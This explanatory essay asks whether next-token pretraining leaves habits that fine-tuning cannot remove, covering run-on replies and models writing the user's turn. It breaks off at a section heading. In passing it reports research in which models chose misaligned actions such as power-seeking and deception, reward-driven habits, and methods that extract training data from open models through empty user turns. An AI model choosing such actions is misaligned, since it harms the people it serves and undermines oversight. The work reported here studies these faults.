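# Does next-token training leave lasting habits in language models that fine-tuning cannot erase?

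## How an assistant is made from a text predictor, and what "erased" would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. In the first, called next-token training or pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. The second stage, post-training, includes all later training and turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and stops when it has answered.

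The first stage trains a model to predict text, which is not what users want from an assistant. A good predictor of web pages keeps writing after an answer because web pages continue, and it writes both sides of a dialogue because transcripts contain both. Finished assistants sometimes also run on past the end of a reply or write the user's next message. Some of these lapses may be habits of the base model that fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) has covered up and can never remove. Others have nothing to do with next-token training, and "never remove" has two quite different meanings.

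### Predicting the next token

Training a network means adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so as to lower a quantity called the loss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the loss for next-token training as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x$ is a document from the training text $\mathcal{D}$, $x_t$ is its token number $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. In words: go through a document token by token, look up the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, take the logarithm, add these up, flip the sign, and average over documents. A token to which the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. At probability 0.5 the cost is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.6, and it grows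 without limit as the probability nears zero. A model therefore does best under this loss if it keeps a little probability on anything that the text might contain.

The formula doesn't distinguish between speakers, or between true and false sentences. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a line about plant breeders' rights, and a statement that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. This is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

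Developers put up with this because prediction teaches so much else. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model can't reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without something like the method of multiplication. They also note that a base model already makes a rudimentary assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a human and a helpful assistant, because the likeliest continuation is then a helpful answer. (Their own thesis, that post-training mostly refines one character among the many the model can simulate, goes further than this.)

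### From base model to assistant

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France. The harness, which is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and decides when it stops, gives the model a single string of tokens. The string follows a chat template, a fixed layout of special tokens that mark who speaks and where each turn ends. In a common layout that Lambert reproduces, the string begins with a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, "What is the capital of France?", a marker that closes the turn, and another line break. It ends with the opening marker again, the word "assistant" and a line break. The model continues the string with "The capital of France is Paris." and the closing marker, which is the end-of-turn token and causes the harness to stop generation. If the user writes again, the harness adds the new message in the same layout and gives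 the model the longer string. A conversation is therefore another document for the model to continue, and the model could predict the user's words like any other tokens.

Instruction tuning, usually the first step of post-training, applies the next-token loss to example conversations in this format. It makes one change, which *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) sets out as a formula. In the notation used above, each token's term gets a switch $m_t$:

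$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The switch $m_t$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for all others. The model reads the user's question as context, but its predictions of the question's tokens don't affect the loss. In the French example, only the sentence about Paris and the closing marker after it count towards the loss. This step therefore trains the model directly on when to end a reply, but it doesn't directly train the model's ability to write a user's message, which came from pretraining.

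*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) also computes the loss on the instruction, masking only the template's tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), which trained 525 models with various weights on prompt and response, still calls zero weight on the prompt the most common choice.

Fine-tuning can change behaviour quickly. Lambert's practice script tunes a base model of about a billion parameters on a small set of human-written examples. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

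In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model then scores whole replies written by the assistant. Training raises the probability of high-scoring replies and lowers that of poor ones, so RLHF also teaches the model what to avoid, while instruction tuning only gives it examples to imitate. Newer pipelines add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

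A model optimized too hard for a reward goes wrong in ways that can look like a relapse into pretraining habits. Lambert lists repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters. Most RLHF implementations therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, based on how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model. The penalty is largest where the new model gives high probability to text that the reference model gave low probability. The optimal model under this penalty is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The penalty directly discourages the new model from drifting away from the instruction-tuned model, but only indirectly from the base model.

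According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty because their runs grew longer and their rewards were harder to over-optimise. Even without it, reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point, because the model trains on its own replies, which already had a fair probability. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the amount a model forgot of its earlier tasks closely tracked how far its probabilities had moved. Reinforcement learning moved them less than instruction tuning did. Training on the model's own replies also means that a fault that appears once in a million replies will rarely be among those the reward model scores, so training will rarely correct it directly.

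The stages also differ greatly in the amount of training data, at least in pipelines with published figures. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models on 550 billion tokens of text and then on about 4 billion tokens of example conversations. Instruction tuning also usually takes smaller steps, with a learning rate that Lambert puts at ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining. Both differences make it plausible that much of the base model survives. Any one behaviour may still be lost, however, because a small change in the weights can take a token's probability from near one to near zero.

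### Four causes of an odd behaviour

When an assistant behaves strangely, the cause may be the prediction objective, the content of the training text, post-training, or the software and sampling settings used to run the model. These causes can produce similar behavior.

The reversal curse is one of the clearest examples of a fault that comes from the training objective. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when the question gives B and asks for A. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces this to the loss. If A always precedes B in the text, training raises the probability of B given A, but not necessarily that of A given B. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) argues more broadly that a model may be optimal at predicting tokens in the order it trained on and poor at any other order, and that common objectives that fill in masked words have a version of the same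 problem. On this account, the fault depends on which tokens the model has to predict from which context. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that do not generate strictly from left to right. The fault is milder in these models, which is evidence that it comes from the objective.

Tice and colleagues ran the opposite experiment. They kept the objective fixed and varied only the AI-related content of the training text, in models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each test question described a scenario and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. On the main question set, the base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.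 All the models then got identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

The content of the training text therefore has an effect that lasts through at least one realistic round of post-training. I would not put much weight on the size of the gap, because the safety examples in that post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, while the test covered power-seeking and deception. The effect also persisted in only one direction, since models trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI did better after post-training than the ordinary models.

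Post-training can create habits of its own. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a concentration that a general trend in web text would not produce. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problem without those words. The habit then spread to conversations without the Nerdy prompt, probably in part because model-written replies were reused as training examples.

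Sometimes an assistant's odd behavior has nothing to do with the model's training. In August 2025, some users who wrote to Claude in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces this to a misconfigured server that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, though someone looking for the base model under the assistant might have mistaken the characters for a sign of it. The following spring, users complained that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug in the harness, the software around the model. After a session had been idle, the harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once.

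A pretraining artefact is an unwanted behaviour that nobody chose and that results from how developers pretrained the model. The goblins and the Thai characters don't meet this definition. Habits that come from the content of the text are pretraining artefacts, but strictly, only faults caused by the training objective are artefacts of *next-token* training. A model that learned by filling in blanks would presumably pick up much the same picture of AI from the same pages.

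It is hard to tell whether a habit comes from the training objective or the training text, because the effect of the objective depends on the text. Next-token prediction makes a model ramble only if the text rambles. Even the reversal curse requires documents in which A reliably comes before B, and researchers have tried to fix it both by changing the objective and by reversing or augmenting the training data. Separating the two causes requires pretraining again with one of them held fixed. Each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though the models were small by current standards.

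### What would count as erased

There is a strict sense in which fine-tuning can't erase anything. The last step of a language model computes a score $z_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training can lower a token's score but not to minus infinity, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Rounding aside, every token therefore has a nonzero probability in every context, as does every finite string of tokens, including a page of rambling after the answer about Paris.

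This is true but of little use here, because it holds equally for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't show that next-token training in particular left anything behind. A positive probability in the model also doesn't mean that users are exposed to the output. Anthropic describes a common safeguard, top-p sampling, which samples only from the most probable tokens up to a cumulative probability threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. A token outside that set can't appear in that position, even though the model gives it some probability.

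The practical sense of "erased" is the one worth arguing about. In this sense, a behaviour is erased if it no longer occurs often enough to matter and can't easily be brought back. Even a rare fault may matter, since one with a one-in-a-million chance per reply will occur about a thousand times in a billion replies. A behaviour can also be absent from ordinary use and still be easy to bring back.

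*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts a dangerous capability as completely removed if restoring it takes about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. The same standard works for habits. A behaviour is *suppressed* if it is rare in ordinary use but a change of input or a little training brings it back. It is *erased* if nobody can recover it with less effort than teaching it from scratch would take. The goblins of GPT-5.5 were suppressed at best, because OpenAI limited them in its coding agent with a line in the prompt and published a command that starts the agent without that line.

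Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, gives some reason to expect that fine-tuning suppresses habits rather than erasing them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only stop the model from producing the unwanted output, and concludes that full, irreversible removal is hard to guarantee. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks built around logical clauses, in which researchers can track an erased concept in the weights. Further training on unrelated clauses brought the concept back and moved the weights almost exactly back along the path they had taken during erasure. These networks are very different from a chat assistant, but if deliberate erasure can be this shallow, we should not assume that ordinary post-training goes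 deeper.

The standard is hard to apply because it requires a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour. If next-token training itself causes the behaviour, no ordinary language model can serve as that comparison, because all of them have had that training. The standard also works poorly for simple habits. If a few hundred steps can teach any model to ramble, then the quick return of rambling after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the old habit was still there.

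Four questions therefore have to be asked of each suspected leftover, and the answers kept apart:

1. Is the behaviour present in the base model?
2. What causes it?
3. What did fine-tuning do to it?
4. What is left in the models of 2025 and 2026?

A "no" to the first question is strong evidence against a leftover, but a "yes" is weaker evidence for one than it used to be, because base models are no longer trained on raw web text alone. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly published family of models whose base training consists of pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, all before instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues put a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into their midtraining so that the base models would know the format of the test. The last question is hard to answer for a different reason, which is that the companies behind the leading assistants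 do not publish full details of their training. The best evidence about causes therefore tends to come from open models, while evidence about what users now encounter often comes from the companies' own reports of what went wrong.

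## Replies that do not stop

Even before fine-tuning, a language model may keep going where a person would stop. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "What is the capital of Germany? What is the capital of Italy?", because a page with one quiz question probably has more. Fine-tuned assistants sometimes answer correctly and then carry on into a second answer or an unrelated web page. In the best-documented cases, the cause was a mistake in the training code or settings, although it looks as if the base model has come back.

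### Learning where a reply ends

Base models learn to stop at the ends of documents. Developers join the training documents into long sequences, separated by an end-of-text token, and the model has to predict that token like any other. In the corpus that Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) used at the Chinese company Baidu, described in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, it made up 0.1% of all tokens, or about 200 million of the 200 billion in their training run. But few documents end right after the answer to a question, so instruction tuning has to teach the model to stop there.

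Chat templates mark the end of a reply in two ways. The template for Tülu uses the same end-of-text token as pretraining, so the model only has to learn to use a familiar token in a new place. Llama 3, Meta's open model family, has a separate end-of-turn token, which lets the software distinguish the end of a turn from the end of a document. Ordinary web text does not contain this token, so it first appears in instruction tuning unless the developers mixed formatted conversations into the earlier training.

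In either case, each reply contains just one example of stopping. In a reply of 300 tokens, 299 of the 300 terms in the loss are examples of not stopping. The model can still learn to stop from the one remaining term, because the loss is so large for a token that the model gave a low probability. This is probably why the practice model in Lambert's script starts to end its answers within a few hundred steps. The number of examples also depends on how developers score long conversations. Some include every assistant turn in the loss. Others include only the last, so a conversation with ten replies provides one example of stopping, unless they split it into ten training examples.

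Training a network to predict where a sequence ends can make it worse at handling sequences longer than those it was trained on. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) compared small networks trained on strings of nested brackets with and without an end token, testing both on strings ten times longer. The networks trained without an end token scored between 0.86 and 0.98 at closing brackets correctly, while those trained with one scored between 0.60 and 0.68. The internal states of the networks trained with an end token also varied more with position in the string, as if they kept a count that broke down beyond the lengths seen in training. The advantage of training without an end token was less consistent in translation from German. This is early work on small models, useful here mainly for showing that a network has to compute when to stop and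 can do so badly.

### When the stop token does not count

Li and colleagues found by accident that a model can keep writing after it has answered if its training doesn't teach it to stop. They continued the pretraining of a partly trained model, and its scores rose on fifteen benchmarks but fell from 47.3 to 25.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. After reading the replies, they attributed the fall to extra text rather than weaker reasoning. On 5,545 questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the model now began with the right answer 69% of the time, up from 50%. But in 62.66% of those cases it then added more text, compared with 0.18% before the extra training, and the scoring program marked most of these replies wrong. About 60% of the additions began with the marker that opens a web page in Baidu's training format. In one reply, the model answered "Yes" to a question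 about a fatal drug error and then continued with a forum page on calculating expected returns.

The data had end-of-text tokens in all the right places, but the training code masked them out of the loss. Li and colleagues repeated the run with the same data and settings, removing only that mask. Additions after a correct answer fell to 0.31% of cases, and the benchmark score rose to 66.4. The share of replies that began with the right answer stayed at 69%, so the mask had affected the model's stopping but not its ability to find the answer.

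A mask of this sort does more harm than simply failing to teach. When the next token is an ordinary word, the derivative of the loss with respect to the end token's score $z_{\text{end}}$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{\text{end}}}\left[-\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right] = P(\text{end} \mid x_{<t})$$

This is always positive, so each ordinary word pushes the end token's score down a little. Only real endings push it up, and the mask removes them. That would explain how a model that had been stopping well could lose the habit with more training.

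The experiment is limited as evidence about assistants because the models had no post-training. The evaluation software had also trimmed the replies before they were counted, so 0.31% isn't the rate at which the model itself failed to stop. Still, this is the cleanest test of the cause, and it counts against blaming next-token training itself, because the model stopped when the loss applied to every token but not when one token was excluded.

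Li and colleagues give no reason for the mask. In instruction tuning, a common reason is padding. Training code fills up short examples with a padding token so that all the examples in a batch have the same length, and it leaves the padding out of the loss. Many models have no separate padding token, so developers use the end token for padding too. If the code then finds the padding by searching for that token, it also leaves out the real one at the end of the reply. Every example in the data still ends correctly, but the model learns nothing from the endings. *How to convert from base to instruct*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the standard advice, which is to end every training example with the end-of-turn token and keep that token in the loss. Changing the settings after training won't teach the model when to stop.

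The opposite mistake, training a model to predict the end token as padding too, makes diffusion language models stop too early. These models fill in a reply of preset length in several passes, so they see long runs of the end token during training. *Rainbow Padding* (2025) fixes this by separating padding from termination. Simply lowering the model's confidence in the end token often made it write a second and third answer.

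Fine-tuning data can also make a model run on without any bug, by making the end token less likely. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) cites work by Yue and colleagues on models that describe pictures. After fine-tuning on long captions, these models often keep writing after they have covered everything relevant, partly because the end token has become less likely.

### When the software does not listen

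Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta released in April 2024, had learned to end its turns but kept generating text after its replies should have ended. A user explained why in *Update generation_config.json*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page. The chat template closes each turn with an end-of-turn token, and the model produced that token at the end of its replies. But the model's settings file listed only the end-of-text token as a reason to stop, so the software treated the end-of-turn token as ordinary text and kept generating.

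When replies did not stop, some users got new text written in the user's name, which the next section covers. One changed the settings and then got an endless series of empty assistant turns. In another thread, *Not stopping after first generation*, the assistant says goodbye, closes its turn, opens a new one and says goodbye again, several times. Meta's model card already described a workaround, passing both tokens to the software as stop signals, and Meta later corrected the files. Five days after one of these corrections, hypocoristique's *Fix eos_token in tokenizer_config.json* proposed the same change for another repository. Some people also had to change an option in their chat program that removed special tokens from the output.

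The model had made the right prediction, though someone who saw only the output might have concluded that Meta's fine-tuning had failed to overcome pretraining. More text after an end-of-turn token is also a reasonable prediction, since another turn usually follows in a conversation. Newer releases make such a mismatch between template and settings less likely. Llama 3 models now come with a list of three stop tokens and Qwen 3 chat models with two, according to Forgather's *eos and generate stopping*, a page of software documentation.

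The sampler, which picks each token from the model's probabilities, can also keep a reply going. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved this for the methods then in common use, in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*. Most samplers consider only the few most likely tokens, or only the most likely one (greedy decoding), and if the end token is never among them, the text never ends. If the sampler considers every token and the model always gives the end token at least some small probability $\xi$, the chance that the text continues after $t$ tokens is at most $(1-\xi)^t$, which shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

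They also showed that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on Wikipedia text and always chose the most likely token. In 37.91% of cases, the model had not finished after 500 tokens. Many of their examples of unending text are stuck in a loop, a fault covered in a section below. A version of GPT-2 whose end-token probability rose with every step always finished, but it predicted text less well.

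### How far reward training can push it down

If the code and settings are right and the model still sometimes runs on, RLHF can penalise this directly. How often the model runs on after that depends on the difference in reward between replies that stop and replies that run on, and on the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

A few lines of algebra give the exact form of the optimum. Fix a prompt, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to a reply $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability under the new model, $r(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise

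$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Now define a candidate for the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

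Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the reference model and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is a KL divergence again, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

To apply this to stopping, suppose that all replies that stop properly earn the same reward and that all replies that run on earn $\Delta$ less. Then

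$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{run on})}{\pi^*(\text{stop})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{run on})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{stop})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta}$$

If the reference is a base model that runs on 30% of the time, a reward gap of $5\beta$ divides the 3-to-7 odds of running on by about 148, which leaves run-ons in about 0.3% of turns. Over 1,000 turns, the chance of at least one run-on is still 94%. With a gap of $10\beta$, the rate falls to about 0.002% a turn and the chance over 1,000 turns to about 2%. A gap of $20\beta$ would bring the rate below one in a billion.

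On this account, the old habit never fully disappears, and its remaining rate is proportional to its original one. But that rate falls so fast as the gap grows that a moderately larger gap makes it negligible. A low original rate also helps. If the reference is an instruction-tuned model that runs on in only 1% of turns, a gap of $5\beta$ lowers the chance of at least one run-on reply in 1,000 turns to about 7%.

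Real training departs from this in several ways. Where developers have dropped the penalty, $\beta$ is zero and the formula no longer predicts any leftover. But training may stop well short of the optimum, since at a rate of 0.002% a million scored replies will contain only about 20 run-ons. The reward gap may also be smaller than the developers intended, because run-on replies are long and reward models can favour long answers (Lambert lists length bias among the known problems of RLHF).

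Sampling also changes the result. If every reply had the same 0.3% chance of running on, the end-of-turn token would have a probability of 99.7% at the point where the reply should end. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99 would then discard every alternative, and no reply would run on. But the same average could arise if one prompt in a hundred had a 29% chance of a run-on and the rest had almost none, and top-p sampling would not prevent those run-ons. The figure of 94% over 1,000 turns assumes that failures are independent and spread evenly. If they cluster around unusual prompts, most users will never see a run-on.

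### What is left in current models

A 2026 post on noperator.dev describes what looks like a run-on reply from Claude's deep research feature. The author had asked about the causes of the First World War, and the task's title began with those words but then changed to something about disabled warnings. The page's code contained a much longer text about turning update warnings back on in Windows and macOS. The author repeated the request for an hour and estimated that 5 to 10% of the titles were long or irrelevant. Most of these had only scraps of broken HTML at the end, but a few had much more, including a request about Hebrew calligraphy lessons in Sydney with the start of a reply, the instructions for writing research titles, and a test scenario about drawing a pelican on a bicycle.

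This resembles what Li and colleagues saw at Baidu, where a short correct answer ran straight into an unrelated document. A model asked for a title of under five words might well produce such text if it missed its stopping point. Anthropic, however, told the author that the interface was displaying internal context from a sub-agent, a helper model that works on part of the task, and that the odd passages were examples Anthropic had written into the system prompt. On that account, the display was at fault for showing text from the model's input.

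These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Anthropic's is better supported because it can check its own logs, and nothing in the post rules it out. A record of the tokens the model generated for the title would show which explanation is right. Without that record, the 5 to 10% rate of strange titles can't serve as an estimate of how often Claude fails to stop.

Direct measurements are scarce, and the most systematic one uses very artificial prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turned random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small model, and counted how often a reply reached 20,000 tokens. To measure rare cases, they kept the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies, generated variants of these, and repeated the process. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort,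 they did this three times, after which about a third of the prompts reached the limit, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.03%. Some of the results for prompts built with the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, are:

| Model | Replies of 20,000 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high effort) | 0.03% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 1.3% |
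| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |

Eshra and colleagues warn that these are not rates for ordinary use, and the details of the tests support this. GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose from 1.8% to 30.5% when the prompts were built from its own vocabulary instead of Qwen's. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, which must explain some of its low rate. The open models ran with greedy decoding, the setting in which GPT-2 often failed to finish, while Claude and GPT-5.4 ran with their providers' usual sampling.

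Length is also a loose measure of failing to stop. In nearly every GPT-5.4 reply that hit the limit, hidden reasoning had used up the whole budget, so the user would have seen no text. Failing to reach an answer has little in common with what a base model does when it answers and then starts generating another web page. Phi-4-reasoning hit the limit on all 200 prompts tried and produced extremely repetitive text each time.

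The larger open models fail to end their replies less often when prompts are closer to real tasks. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that under 1% of replies from Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B reached the 8,000-token limit without ending, against about 6% for the smaller Gemma-4-12B. The models were following a scheme of tags that they had never trained on. According to the paper, this scheme caused the unfinished replies, and training on it should reduce them.

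## Writing the user's side of the conversation

When some people ran Llama 3 with the wrong stop settings, the model finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message, because a user message usually follows a reply. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people tend to write at that point, and later training changes those predictions, often considerably, without removing them.

### Why a text predictor writes both parts

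A base model may follow one quiz question with more, and it can likewise follow instructions with more instructions. *The Turking Test* (2020) gave a pretrained model written instructions for tasks such as making up questions about a news story. The model sometimes wrote further instructions or extended the material it was supposed to work on. For example, given a list of highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver, it wrote more highlights instead of questions.

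Dialogue works the same way, except that the model also has to guess who is speaking. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the next turn, and $z$ is whoever might be writing it, including that person's mood, beliefs and aims. The formula means picking a plausible speaker and then writing what that speaker would write. The training text doesn't label $z$, so the model has to infer it. If two people have been taking turns and the first has just finished, the second almost certainly comes next, and the model switches to that person without instruction.

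A model can also write the user's side within its own reply. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which tested 28 models on questions about cause and effect, reports that some of them answered in the expected form and then began writing more questions.

### What happens when only the replies count

Instruction tuning usually leaves the user's words out of the loss. One might expect the model's predictions of those words to stay exactly as pretraining left them, but they don't, because the same weights produce both sides. Suppose that one training step, with learning rate $\eta$, raises the log-probability of a token $a$ in a reply. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a token $u$ in some user's message then changes by

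$$\Delta \log P_\theta(u) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(u) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a)$$

Each gradient lists how much the log-probability would change if each weight moved a little. Training on the reply also makes the user's token more likely if the two lists mostly agree in sign, and less likely if they mostly disagree. The mask stops the model from being trained directly on user tokens, but nothing in the loss controls this indirect effect. RLHF doesn't control it either, because both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the reference model cover only the assistant's replies.

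In normal use, a model never has to write the text that follows a user marker. If it writes the user's next message inside its own reply, however, post-training acts on those tokens because they are part of the reply. The fine-tuning examples end without them, and a reward model can give replies that contain them a lower score. Post-training therefore discourages the fault that users see directly, but affects the underlying ability to write user messages only indirectly.

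Some developers deliberately train models to write users' messages. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) kept user messages in the loss because the work required a model of what users write, and the resulting model could also simulate users. In the experiments in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, giving the prompt a low-to-moderate weight in the loss produced the best assistants. Developers who do this will train their models to predict users' messages even if they have no use for a simulated user.

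### Giving a finished model an empty user turn

The clearest evidence that fine-tuned models can still write the user's side comes from *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for making training data. *Magpie* gave fine-tuned open models only the chat template up to where the user's message would start. The models wrote a message and ended it with a stop token. Each message was then fed back in the normal way to collect a reply. The 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct produced 4 million requests with replies, 3 million of them from the smaller model. Those 3 million requests took about an hour and a half to generate on a server with four GPUs, and their replies took another 50 hours.

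More than half of the requests in the 70B model's set asked for information, and the rest included creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. A Llama 3 8B base model tuned on 300,000 filtered pairs from this set roughly matched Meta's own 8B assistant on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, but did much worse on school mathematics. Xu and colleagues note that the method works even where the developers masked the instructions during tuning. They suggest that models keep an implicit memory of the instructions they saw, but leave the question open.

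Later work supports the idea of a memory. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used the same method on OLMo 2, a model with published training data. They drew a million samples from the 13B version and used a second model, which scores texts by similarity of meaning, to find each sample's closest match in the instruction-tuning data. Some samples were near copies. One had the same algebra problem and correct answer as a training example, with only the wrong answer options changed. Samples that began with the chat template's user marker were closer to the tuning data on average (0.892 on a scale where 1 is identical) than samples that began with only the end-of-text token (0.857). The method requires control over the template, so it doesn't directly work on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

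What a finished model writes in an empty user turn depends partly on post-training. The model learns to write as other speakers during pretraining, but the chat markers usually first appear in post-training, where the model learns to associate them with the requests that follow them.

Barbero and colleagues also recovered questions word for word from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. This is odd, since reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and doesn't directly train it to write the questions. Yet many training questions had become more probable, some rising from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. Barbero and colleagues have no firm explanation. The model uses the same weights for questions and answers, so training on answers can also affect the questions, but that alone doesn't explain why the effect is so large.

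Continuing a conversation as the user is harder than opening one. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had each of 11 open models answer a question, then opened a user turn and let the same model fill it. Another model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something in the conversation. With greedy decoding, the models produced almost no genuine follow-ups on school mathematics problems, and five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced none. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws from the model's own probabilities, raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from zero to 22% on those problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on a set of hard science questions.

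The failures under greedy decoding differed between model families:

| Family | Most common failure | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Repeats the original question | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss | Repeats or paraphrases the assistant's answer | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | Writes planning notes in the assistant's style | 43.0% |

Repeating the question is a sensible prediction if most tuning conversations had a single exchange, because the text after a user marker was then usually an opening question. Shekkizhar and colleagues consider this explanation but can't check it, since they have no access to the models' post-training data. The input also matters. When they cut off the end of the assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's genuine follow-ups on the mathematics problems, such as "Complete your answer," rose from 1% to 55%.

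Realistic follow-ups are suppressed in these models rather than erased, by the standard set out earlier, because changing the sampling or input brings many of them back. The study did not include base models, so it can't show how much of the skill came from pretraining.

Fine-tuning can change how a model writes the user's turns even when the loss excludes them. Shekkizhar and colleagues tuned Qwen3.5-2B on about 5,000 examples taken from longer conversations about mathematics, computing the loss only on the assistant's words. Genuine follow-ups rose from 1% to 48% on an instruction-following test unrelated to the training data, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 62.9% to 40.3%.

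### The coin that favours one side

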